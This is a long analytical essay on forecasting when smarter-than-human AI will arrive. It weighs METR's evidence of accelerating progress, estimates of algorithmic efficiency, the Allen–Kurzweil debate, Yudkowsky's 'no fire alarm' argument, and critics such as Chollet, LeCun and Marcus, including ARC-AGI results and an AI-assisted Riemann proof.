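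The February date is the least convincing of these. Filtering on 1.7 discards over 96% of the futures in Kokotajlo's version of the model and at least as many in the others. In most of the remaining futures, AI already chose experiments about as well as a median researcher in September 2026. If something missing from the model caused the speed-up, those futures match November for the wrong reason and may be a poor guide to February. The group looked for the mistake in its model but reached no firm conclusion.

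The simpler methods agree more closely, but they aren't independent, because most rely on data from Anthropic, METR's estimate, or both. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly because they thought it urgent, and they warned that it might contain errors. They named METR's report as the biggest reason for their change of mind. For a reader who doubts the 80% figure, the methods support much less of the revision than their agreement suggests. Even so, several of the methods give 2027 or 2028 while assuming no further speed-up from automation, because recent progress has been so fast.

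### Other ways to read the data

METR compared the slopes of two straight lines that meet around October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws the chart to show that scores may instead have jumped when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, and then risen at 1.63 times the earlier slope. This fits the data about as well as METR's lines. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump alone, so there is still some acceleration, but less than METR's lines imply.

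The difference has a fairly small effect on a forecast date. Scores on METR's chart now rise by about 29 points a year, which implies that they rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025. Another 29 points would take 12 months at the new rate, about 14 months at 1.63 times the old rate, and 23 months at the old rate.

The earlier slope is uncertain too. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change since, and that the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check. METR also lists reasons why its estimate could be too low, such as signs that some growth rates have risen again recently. Anthropic was catching up with its rivals for part of the period, so it may have accelerated more than the field as a whole. Epoch AI's index of the best public models shows no comparable doubling, though it leaves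 out the unreleased models that make METR's trend line steeper.

Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google suggest slower progress, because they show AI doing much worse on real research tasks than on benchmarks. But Naam makes little use of data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published anything as detailed. The best evidence for a speed-up comes from Anthropic and the best evidence against it from OpenAI and Google, so both could be accurate for the companies they cover.

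Rising spending could produce some of the same acceleration without a self-sustaining loop. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. More revenue pays for more computing power. Much of the acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If Anthropic keeps up that pace as its share rises, growth in the total will approach tenfold a year. It can exceed that rate only if one of the companies grows faster than before.

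METR's finding on compute concerns training. A company can also buy more chips to run experiments and research agents. AI may then be doing the extra work, but the growth comes from the larger budget, and this progress would slow when spending slowed. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

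Whether feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself, a question that Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham took up in a July note for METR, is therefore still open even if AI has doubled the rate of progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, keeps the two apart. He now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner than he did, but has become only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. He divides the loop into three stages, which correspond roughly to the three exponents in the condition:

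- **From better AI to more research labour (σ).** This stage looks much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in useful labour.
- **From more labour to more research overall (λ).** A doubling of progress without a matching rise in compute rules out the view that experiments were already a tight limit. They could still become one later, and Davidson always found that version more plausible.
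- **From more research to better AI (β).** Some of the recent gains came because progress had become easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, so he thinks each unit of research buys a little more than he had assumed.

Davidson's view about experiments is consistent with a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 followed by several years of merely fast progress, because automated researchers would share the same chips and each would wait longer for its results. If AI's help has so far been a one-time boost, growth in Anthropic's scores should slow towards 15 points a year as the easy ideas run out, but if the feedback loop is strengthening, growth should soon exceed 29 points a year.

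## The argument that software, not hardware, sets the date

Forecasts based on chips, training compute or benchmark scores take for granted that somebody will have the right programs when the curve reaches its threshold. Critics argue that writing those programs is the hard part:

1. A fast computer does nothing intelligent without the right program.
2. Writing that program requires discoveries nobody has made yet.
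3. Discoveries don't come at a rate anyone can measure.
4. So no hardware curve can give a date for smarter-than-human AI.

Hardly anyone disputes the first claim. In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier recalled a laptop that took about an hour to index his files. Ten years later, indexing took all night on a far faster laptop, because the problems people give computers grow too. People disagree about whether human-level programs need new discoveries, and whether anyone can forecast when those will come.

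### Allen and Greaves against Kurzweil

In MIT Technology Review in October 2011, Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's prediction that the Singularity would arrive by 2045. They argued that nobody could write software as capable as a person without a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, which researchers had barely begun to acquire. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) reconstructs their reasoning. Developers could produce such software by studying the brain until they understood it, copying it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely to succeed by 2045.

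Their main reason was the "complexity brake": as scientists learn more about a natural system, further progress gets harder because it requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Their second reason, which appears in the parts of the essay reprinted in *Existential risk from AI*, was that science advances irregularly, with unpredictable insights between long stretches of slow laboratory work. They argued that copying the brain would not avoid the problem, because a diagram of its structure wouldn't explain how it works, just as a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy doesn't explain how the bird flies. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* highlights this analogy.

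A week later, Kurzweil complained in *Kurzweil responds* (2011) that they had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the book he wrote to answer such objections. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) includes long extracts from his reply.

Allen and Greaves had said that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns was not a physical law, and that laws like it "work until they don't". Kurzweil answered that nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, yet the laws of thermodynamics predict the behavior of the whole gas precisely. He argued that technology is similarly predictable overall, even though single projects are not. But totals are reliably predictable only when they combine many independent events. The random variation in a total, relative to its size, is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of events. That is one part in 100 billion for 10^22 molecules, but one half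 for four breakthroughs in a decade. Kurzweil's analogy therefore fits chip prices, which reflect thousands of small improvements, much better than rare discoveries.

Allen and Greaves wrote that evolution had shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job. Kurzweil replied that this was impossible, because the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information, while a brain of entirely unique circuits would need hundreds of trillions. He concluded that the brain must repeat a few patterns an enormous number of times. The biologist PZ Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, had already objected that individual neurons differ in important ways that the genome doesn't specify. Kurzweil accepted that learning adds a lot of information, but pointed out that AI systems can learn too.

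Kurzweil's argument suggests that the program for a learning mind could be fairly short, but it doesn't establish how long people will take to find it. A program of 50 million bytes is one of 2^400,000,000 possible programs of that length.

Kurzweil also denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He wanted scans to help researchers work out what each type of neuron does and how the brain's modules connect.

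### What language models bypassed

Both sides therefore expected brain science to supply much of the missing software. Cannon (2011) objected in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can scan and simulate a brain without understanding it. He was right that building a capable system doesn't require a theory of how it works, although nobody has built one by scanning brains. Developers built language models from artificial neural networks, which early researchers had loosely modelled on neurons, but they did so without a theory of human cognition. Researchers still can't explain much of what the trained models do.

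The complexity brake may still hold in neuroscience, but AI developers made progress without first working out how the brain works. Allen and Greaves had considered building a mind from scratch, and their clearest mistake was thinking that AI research was improving too slowly to do it. Their claim about 2045 could still be true, for instance if present methods lack some key ability.

New ideas in AI research get harder to find, but that doesn't have to slow progress. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cite an economic study which found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took over 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Companies hired the extra researchers, so density kept doubling.

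AI Impacts noted that Allen and Greaves gave no measurements of progress in brain science or AI. Without them, readers can't tell whether progress is too slow to produce smarter-than-human AI by a particular date.

### Measuring progress in software

Researchers have since measured the speed of algorithmic progress, which bears on the claim that discoveries have no measurable rate. They usually fix a level of performance and record how the compute needed to reach it falls over time.

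Hernandez and Brown trained a series of image-recognition networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The most efficient network of 2019 needed 1/44 as much compute as AlexNet, which means the compute required halved every 16 months. Cotra relied on this halving time.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. It fitted a scaling law that treats later models as if they had more parameters and training data than they really have. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

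*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to put 179 models on one scale. Its estimate of the rate of software progress was higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, arrived at a much higher rate. In late 2025, he concluded from a rough analysis that the compute needed to match an existing model's benchmark performance might be falling by as much as 60-fold a year.

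At the low end, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the total gain by adding up the gains from individual inventions, using experiments and published estimates (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*). They could account for about 2.1-fold a year.

| Estimate | Performance measured by | Gain per year | Time for a thousandfold gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition | 1.7-fold | 13 years |
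| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss on text | 2.1-fold | 9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on text | 2.8-fold | 7 years |
| Scher | Benchmark scores | Up to 60-fold | Under 2 years |

The estimates differ partly because they are based on different measures. Loss on text reflects only the first stage of training. Benchmark scores also rise when developers add reinforcement learning, give the model worked examples, or train a small model on the answers of a large one. In the last case, the small model looks very efficient because the estimate leaves out the compute that went into the large one.

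Small decisions about method also change the estimates. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one. Ho and colleagues can't fully separate the effects of better algorithms and larger training runs in their data, because developers adopted both at the same time. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could reduce the estimated total by about a factor of ten.

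These measurements show that algorithmic progress has been fast, and they refute the claim that nobody can measure it. But the estimates imply that another thousandfold gain could take anywhere from under two years to 13 years. They also all measure how much less compute developers need to repeat something they have already done. Hernandez and Brown thought that new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than these efficiency gains, and smarter-than-human AI would be a new capability.

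### Rare breakthroughs

A forecaster can extend an average rate with some confidence if it comes from hundreds of small improvements. Optimisation software is a good example. On a benchmark of 1,892 practical problems, run on fixed hardware, solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. (The benchmark's designer ran a company that sold one of them.)

Progress in language models seems to have been less even. The transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, lets a model relate each token directly to the ones before it. It replaced designs such as the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Ho and colleagues estimated that switching to the transformer helped as much as using about 7 times as much compute, with an interval from 3 to 46. That is about a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of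 ordinary progress.

Gundlach and colleagues gave the transformer far more credit. They removed newer components from a small language model and found that most had each improved efficiency less than twofold. Together, the changes they tested made a modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at small scale, although multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7. They then extrapolated the gap between the two designs to the compute levels of 2023. By that estimate, the transformer contributed a factor of 352 to a total 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or 72% on a logarithmic scale. Without it, efficiency would have grown by a factor of about 1.2 a year instead of 2.1.

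If they are right, the average rate depends mostly on one invention in 11 years. If such inventions arrive at random, one in 11 years is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from one every two years to one every four centuries. A forecaster can't tell from this record whether the next decade will bring no transformer-sized inventions or several. The claim about unpredictable discoveries is therefore strongest for rare breakthroughs, and it matters only if smarter-than-human AI needs another one.

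### Does software depend on hardware?

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers overrate the discoveries they think AI needs. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision first tried to program in what human experts know. This helped for a while, but then progress levelled off. Eventually someone did better with search or learning, general methods that improve as computing power grows. On this view, the missing software doesn't have to contain an account of how people think.

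But researchers had to discover the general methods too, and Sutton's history doesn't show how often such discoveries happen. Sutton himself doubts that today's language models are the method that will succeed.

The writer Gwern Branwen made a more specific argument in "The Scaling Hypothesis", a 2020 essay prompted by GPT-3. GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but over 100 times as many parameters, and it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt without being trained specifically to do so. Branwen's stronger version of the hypothesis holds that once researchers have a network design that can use more and more compute, larger networks will develop increasingly sophisticated abilities because those abilities help them predict their training data. If so, researchers had already made most of the necessary discoveries by 2020, and hardware would largely set the date.

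Progress since 2020 has mostly fitted his hypothesis, but developers also had to learn how to train models to reason. Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the earlier gains in text prediction to larger models and datasets, and 5–40% to better algorithms.

Such percentages assume that the two contributions are separable, but Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that they are not. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 8-fold at the weakest performance level they compared, about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, and several hundredfold, by extrapolation, at those of 2023. Because this advantage grows with compute, software appears to improve even when nobody invents anything. If developers only trained larger versions of the same modern transformer, its efficiency would rise 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but would not rise when measured against a standard transformer.

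The result is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, and the settings used for the LSTM may not have been the best ones. If the result holds, a trend in hardware also partly reflects progress in software. Researchers may need large computers to notice an invention whose benefits are small at small scale. A slowdown in compute growth would then slow algorithmic progress too, and forecasts that assume the old rate of algorithmic progress after compute stalls would give dates that are too early.

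*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme model in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. With 1,000 units of training compute, raising algorithm quality from 100 to 1,000 makes AI ten times as capable, but raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 has no effect until compute grows. But the paper also suggests that researchers developed algorithms for large scale because they expected ever more compute. If compute stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that make better use of a fixed amount.

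### Swapping 1990 and today

A thought experiment shows why the effects of hardware and software are hard to separate. Suppose today's algorithms had been available in 1990. The Cray Y-MP, a leading supercomputer that year, had a peak speed of about 2.7 × 10^9 FLOP/s, so it could perform at most 8.4 × 10^16 FLOP in a year. With modern methods and 20 training tokens per parameter, that would be enough to train a model with about 26 million parameters, far smaller than the smallest version of GPT-2. Training Chinchilla on the Cray would take seven million years.

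Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms give a total gain of perhaps 20-fold over the methods of 2012 at 10^16 FLOP. The gain would be larger over the methods of 1990, which predate the LSTM. But 20-fold is less than the 32-fold gain that hardware makes in a decade if it doubles every two years.

Suppose we sent today's chips to the researchers of 1990 instead. One H100 does a year of the Cray's work in about a minute and a half. Researchers already knew how to train neural networks and had built one that read handwritten digits. Ho and colleagues mention that Andrej Karpathy later retrained that network with modern techniques and cut its errors by 60% without making it bigger. The researchers of 1990 would have lacked those techniques and, more seriously, the text of the internet. If they had invented the LSTM and stopped there, they would have needed about 3,360 times as much compute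 to match a typical large model of 2023. If compute grew fivefold a year and someone could pay for it, that would be a delay of five years.

They probably wouldn't have stopped there, because fast computers would have let them test ideas in minutes instead of months. This supports Moravec's view that researchers make progress once they have the hardware to experiment on. We can't tell from the thought experiment how long they would have taken.

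Modern chips seem more valuable than modern algorithms, but the value of each depends on whether the other is already available. Modern algorithms provide perhaps a 20-fold gain on a small computer and a thousands-fold gain on a large one, so no fixed share of progress can be credited to software.

Researchers have actually run this swap for solvers, programs that test whether the conditions in a logical formula can all hold at once. Ho and colleagues recount that solvers from 2019 running on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019. In that field, two decades of software progress helped about as much as two decades of hardware progress.

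### No fire alarm

In his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Yudkowsky argued more broadly that people often can't tell when a technology will arrive, even if they are right that it will and even if they are building it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for another fifty years. The brothers flew their own aeroplane in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he supervised the first one.

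The title of Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" refers to an experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room. Most people who were alone reported it, but few did when two actors beside them ignored it. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave. Yudkowsky expected that no comparable event would make everyone agree that human-level AI was close, and that experts would still think it was far off shortly before it arrived.

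Yudkowsky's examples show that inventors' hunches can be badly wrong, but they are weaker evidence against trend extrapolation, because neither Wright nor Fermi got his estimate by extending a measured quantity. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2021 that powered flight came soon after engines became light enough for their power, so someone who tracked engines might have done better than Wilbur Wright. The Wrights still had to discover how to control an aeroplane, but they did so within a few years. Yudkowsky also chose technologies that came sooner than their inventors expected, whereas fusion power has taken longer than expected.

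The best reply to Yudkowsky is that Fermi's later work made the timing of a chain reaction predictable. A chain reaction sustains itself when each splitting atom causes, on average, at least one more to split. In 1941 Fermi's team measured that average at 0.87 for an early arrangement of uranium and graphite. They improved the materials until their tests pointed to a value above 1, and in December 1942 Fermi calculated in advance which layer of the pile would start the reaction. Nobody could have made such a forecast before the discovery of fission in 1938, but within four years physicists had a quantity they could measure and a threshold they understood.

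AI forecasters also have measured quantities, but they don't know what value of any of them would produce smarter-than-human AI, whereas Fermi knew that a chain reaction would sustain itself once the neutron multiplication factor reached 1. This uncertainty isn't a reason to favour a late date. Yudkowsky's examples are of technologies that arrived decades earlier than predicted, and forecasters who can't tell whether a discovery is missing must also allow that researchers may have already made it.

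## The argument that present methods lack something the trends do not measure

A score can rise for years while some other ability that general intelligence needs doesn't improve. A forecaster who extends the score's curve may then predict every later score correctly and still give far too early a date for smarter-than-human AI.

The first-step fallacy is the assumption that early successes in AI lie on a continuous path to human-level intelligence, so that every improvement counts as progress along it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised this assumption, credited the name to the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In a 2012 paper, Dreyfus quoted his brother Stuart, who compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. A chart of the monkey's height above the ground would show steady growth until it reached the top of the tree,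 perhaps 30 metres up, but practice at climbing wouldn't help it cover the remaining 384,000 kilometres.

Dreyfus was originally writing about programs that followed hand-written rules. He was largely right about that method, which never produced common sense, but he was less reliable about particular tasks. In 1965 he stressed how badly chess programs played, and in 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat him at chess.

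Early progress can look much the same whether a method will eventually stall or go all the way to smarter-than-human AI. A critic who thinks present methods lack some ability can make the claim testable by naming the ability and building a test for it. If scores on that test stay flat while models get bigger and their other scores rise, the critic has found a gap. If the scores rise too, either the models have acquired the ability or the test was a poor measure of it. A new test helps to tell which, because developers can't have trained a model on puzzles that nobody had written yet.

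People who trust the trends can point to many abilities that AI was said to lack and later gained. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, recalls that until about a decade earlier AI couldn't match people at naming the object in a picture, transcribing speech or resolving simple ambiguities in a sentence. None of these is a major challenge any more. He doubts that the change is only an effect of how people measure AI, because its practical uses grew at the same time. This record is a good reason to distrust any single claim that AI can't do something, but it is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because tests of the ability that is hardest to acquire would be among the last that AI passes.

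### What might be missing

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. If one player reaches a given standard at chess after 100 games and another after a million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

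Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models lack a model of the physical world that would let them plan and predict the results of their actions. He often compares their training data with what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the eyes send the brain 2 million bytes a second, that comes to about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. The comparison shows that text isn't the only large source of data, but most visual data is repetitive, and people born blind grow up just as intelligent without it.

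LeCun has also argued that mistakes accumulate as a model writes. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is:

**(1 − e)ⁿ**

A model that gets one token in 1,000 wrong would produce a correct 1,000-token answer 37% of the time and a correct 10,000-token answer almost never. The formula assumes that the model can't notice a mistake and go back, but reasoning models now often do this. LeCun hasn't changed his mind about the method. He left Meta to start a company that builds world models, and in September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy reported that he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

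Gary Marcus thinks the missing ability is reliable reasoning. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), he objected that a chart of time horizons at 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. He also wrote that a model with a 16-hour horizon in software can't necessarily do most things people do in 16 hours, such as watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly. He credits much of the recent progress to symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and programs that check a model's work, and has long argued that AI needs to combine such tools with neural networks. In September he disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

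Another group of critics thinks AI can't learn on the job. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it loses whatever it works out in one session unless somebody saves it as text. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this in 2025 to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom tries once and leaves written notes for the next. Rich Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", told Patel that September that language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, and have no goal that would let them learn from the consequences of their actions. A month later Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, listed continual learning among several missing abilities that he thought would take about a decade to supply. In February 2026 he revised part of his assessment, writing that coding agents had hardly worked before December and now did.

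Several of these critics expect that somebody will soon find what they think is missing, so their dates are closer to the trend forecasters' than their arguments suggest. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does. In 2025, Chollet cut his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to five.

The same distinction applies to a widely quoted survey of researchers, which a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reported in March 2025. The survey asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% of those who answered said "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The question gave no date and didn't define a current approach. A researcher who expected AGI in 2030 from present methods plus one new idea could honestly have answered "very unlikely". The survey had 475 respondents, about two-thirds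 of them academics, and the report appeared only six months after the first reasoning models. It is decent evidence that most respondents thought larger models alone wouldn't be enough, but it provides little evidence about when AGI will arrive.

### ARC-AGI, from puzzles to games

Chollet published a test, ARC-AGI, along with his definition. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns one grid into the other. The rule might be to fill each closed shape with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule from these examples and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each puzzle uses a different rule and some puzzles are kept secret, so memorising old ones should help very little.

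For five years, results on the test strongly supported Chollet. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although training compute had grown about a hundredfold and scores on exams had risen sharply. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. Chollet had been right that larger models weren't enough, but OpenAI closed most of the gap with a single change of method.

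A weakness of the test was that brute force could solve about half its puzzles. In a 2020 contest, the winning program solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written grid operations, and the entries together solved 49%. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, removed the puzzles that brute force could solve from ARC-AGI-2 and added ones that combine several rules. For each puzzle in the new version, at least two people found the solution within two attempts.

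ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small video games that have no instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how the rules change from level to level. People can finish all of the games. ARC Prize scores efficiency as well as success, and at launch it used this rule for each level, with a maximum of 100%:

**score = (actions a person needed / actions the AI needed)²**

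An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

| Version | Launch | Early score | Later score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | About 3% (o3, April 2025) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

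Claude Opus 5 reached 30% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, between the two scores in the last row. Squaring makes the early systems' performance look worse than it was. If a system finished every level with equal efficiency, a score of 0.5% would mean it took 14 times as many actions as a person, and 62.7% would mean 1.26 times as many. In practice, weak systems fail many levels outright.

ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on the same day, each from a different harness (the software that connects a model to the test). Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory. OpenAI said Astra had saturated the test. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare models, and said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI.

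ARC Prize's launch paper describes a harness, built by outside researchers, that took Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. That harness helped only where its design happened to suit the game. OpenAI's features worked on nearly all the games, which is more impressive if OpenAI built those features for long tasks in general than if it tuned them on games like these. For someone forecasting when AI will outperform people, a model and its memory software count as one system, and 99.9% is a fair measure of what that system can do on this test.

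This record may mean that AI has acquired the ability Chollet described. ARC Prize doesn't publish the games it uses for scoring, and even with the standard harness, Astra scored more than a hundred times the best score at launch. The systems have also become much cheaper to run, which matters because Chollet's definition is about efficiency. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the original puzzles at a cost of 52 cents per puzzle.

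The other reading is that developers learned to train for this kind of test, using published examples and thousands of similar puzzles they could generate. In late 2025 ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's usual numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Stronger evidence is that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 in February 2026 and 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 the following month. If it had acquired a general ability to learn new skills, it would probably have done better on ARC-AGI-3's games.

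Both readings are probably partly right. The drop from 98% to 0.37% strongly suggests that mastering one version didn't give models the general ability. But the time from launch to a high score fell from five years to 11 months, and then to about five months for a score of 62.7%. Developers may be training for each test, but they now meet its requirements very quickly, and a gap that closes within a year barely affects a forecast for 2035. The next version will provide the best evidence if models finished before its release are tested on it with the standard harness.

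### Proofs nobody had written

A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that no one had solved. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero and limits how irregularly prime numbers can be distributed. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes about six weeks of work in which Alpöge chose directions and Claude proposed and developed the arguments, with Claude's role growing towards the end.

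Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checking programs, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

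People can check whether the proof is right without trusting Anthropic, but they have to take the account of Claude's contribution on trust because it comes from an Anthropic employee. Mathematicians still have to understand the argument, which Alpöge admits he doesn't fully follow. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The proof is already more readable because Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. At 50 lines a page, that is about 1,500 pages instead of nearly 350,000.

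Other results have been checked less. thezvi also reports that Anthropic has proved that VP is not equal to VNP. This problem is an algebraic relative of P versus NP, but solving it doesn't settle P versus NP. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors.

The Riemann proof is strong evidence against treating LeCun's formula as a limit on AI. With one uncorrected mistake per 100,000 lines, a proof of 17 million lines would contain about 170 mistakes. Lean rejects a faulty step and the model can try again, so errors don't accumulate. Marcus can reply that this system combines neural networks with symbolic tools, as he recommended. He has a good case about the design, but it gives little reason to forecast a later arrival, because developers already use these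 tools.

The proof is weaker evidence about learning on the job. Alpöge said the work had produced over 250,000 pages, so written notes can evidently support a very long project, at least in a subject where everything relevant can be written down. The proof also doesn't show whether AI can choose a worthwhile problem, because Riemann posed this one 167 years ago and Alpöge decided to work on it.

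### Tests of judgement

Many jobs have nothing like Lean to check the work. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that workers are sometimes unsure what needs doing and may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well. METR's original time-horizon tasks left out such work, and Witkin objected to the omission.

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that call for judgement. In one of the two that Newsroom America describes, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments, a task with no answer key of the kind a coding problem has, and did worse than people. In September METR (2026) had also tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated, one of five tasks in its pre-release evaluation of the model.

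The models' failure to design a useful evaluation is striking because they do well at long programming tasks. But it is hard to judge their ability from this result without knowing how often a good researcher's first proposals would pass. Even if a model submitted 20 designs and none was useful, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The models' judgement is also improving. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. That bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR's staff. A doubling time can't be calculated from two verbal ratings, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, wasn't surprised that models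 fell short on open-ended work.

Judgement may plausibly lag because reinforcement learning depends on checkable results. Rewarding a model for choosing a good research direction is hard when people may not know for years whether it was good. Users' reports of the newest models are mixed. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi finds that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom thezvi quotes in his weekly newsletter, praised Google's latest Gemini models for picking out the important results of an experiment and suggesting follow-ups she hadn't thought of.

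If judgement only lags behind programming, a forecaster can allow for the lag by predicting a later date. This doesn't work if present methods can't produce judgement at all, because the date then depends on a discovery. The improvement over the past year suggests a lag, but this is weak evidence because it rests on only two ratings.

### What would count against each side

Each critic's claim implies something that people could observe within a few years, and so does the opposing view that present methods are enough.

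| Missing ability | Would count against the critic | Would count against the critic's opponents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning new skills efficiently (Chollet) | Models finished before a new test appears match people on it at once | Models that master each test start near zero on every new one |
| A model of the physical world (LeCun) | Robots run by language models handle unfamiliar household jobs with as little practice as a person | Such robots stop improving with more data, while LeCun's kind of system overtakes them |
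| Reliable reasoning (Marcus) | Time horizons at 99% success grow as fast as those at 50% | The 50% horizon reaches months while the 99% horizon stays at minutes |
| Learning on the job (Sutton, Patel, Karpathy) | An agent improves over six months in a job as much as a new employee, without retraining | Agents succeed no more often in their sixth month than in their first week |
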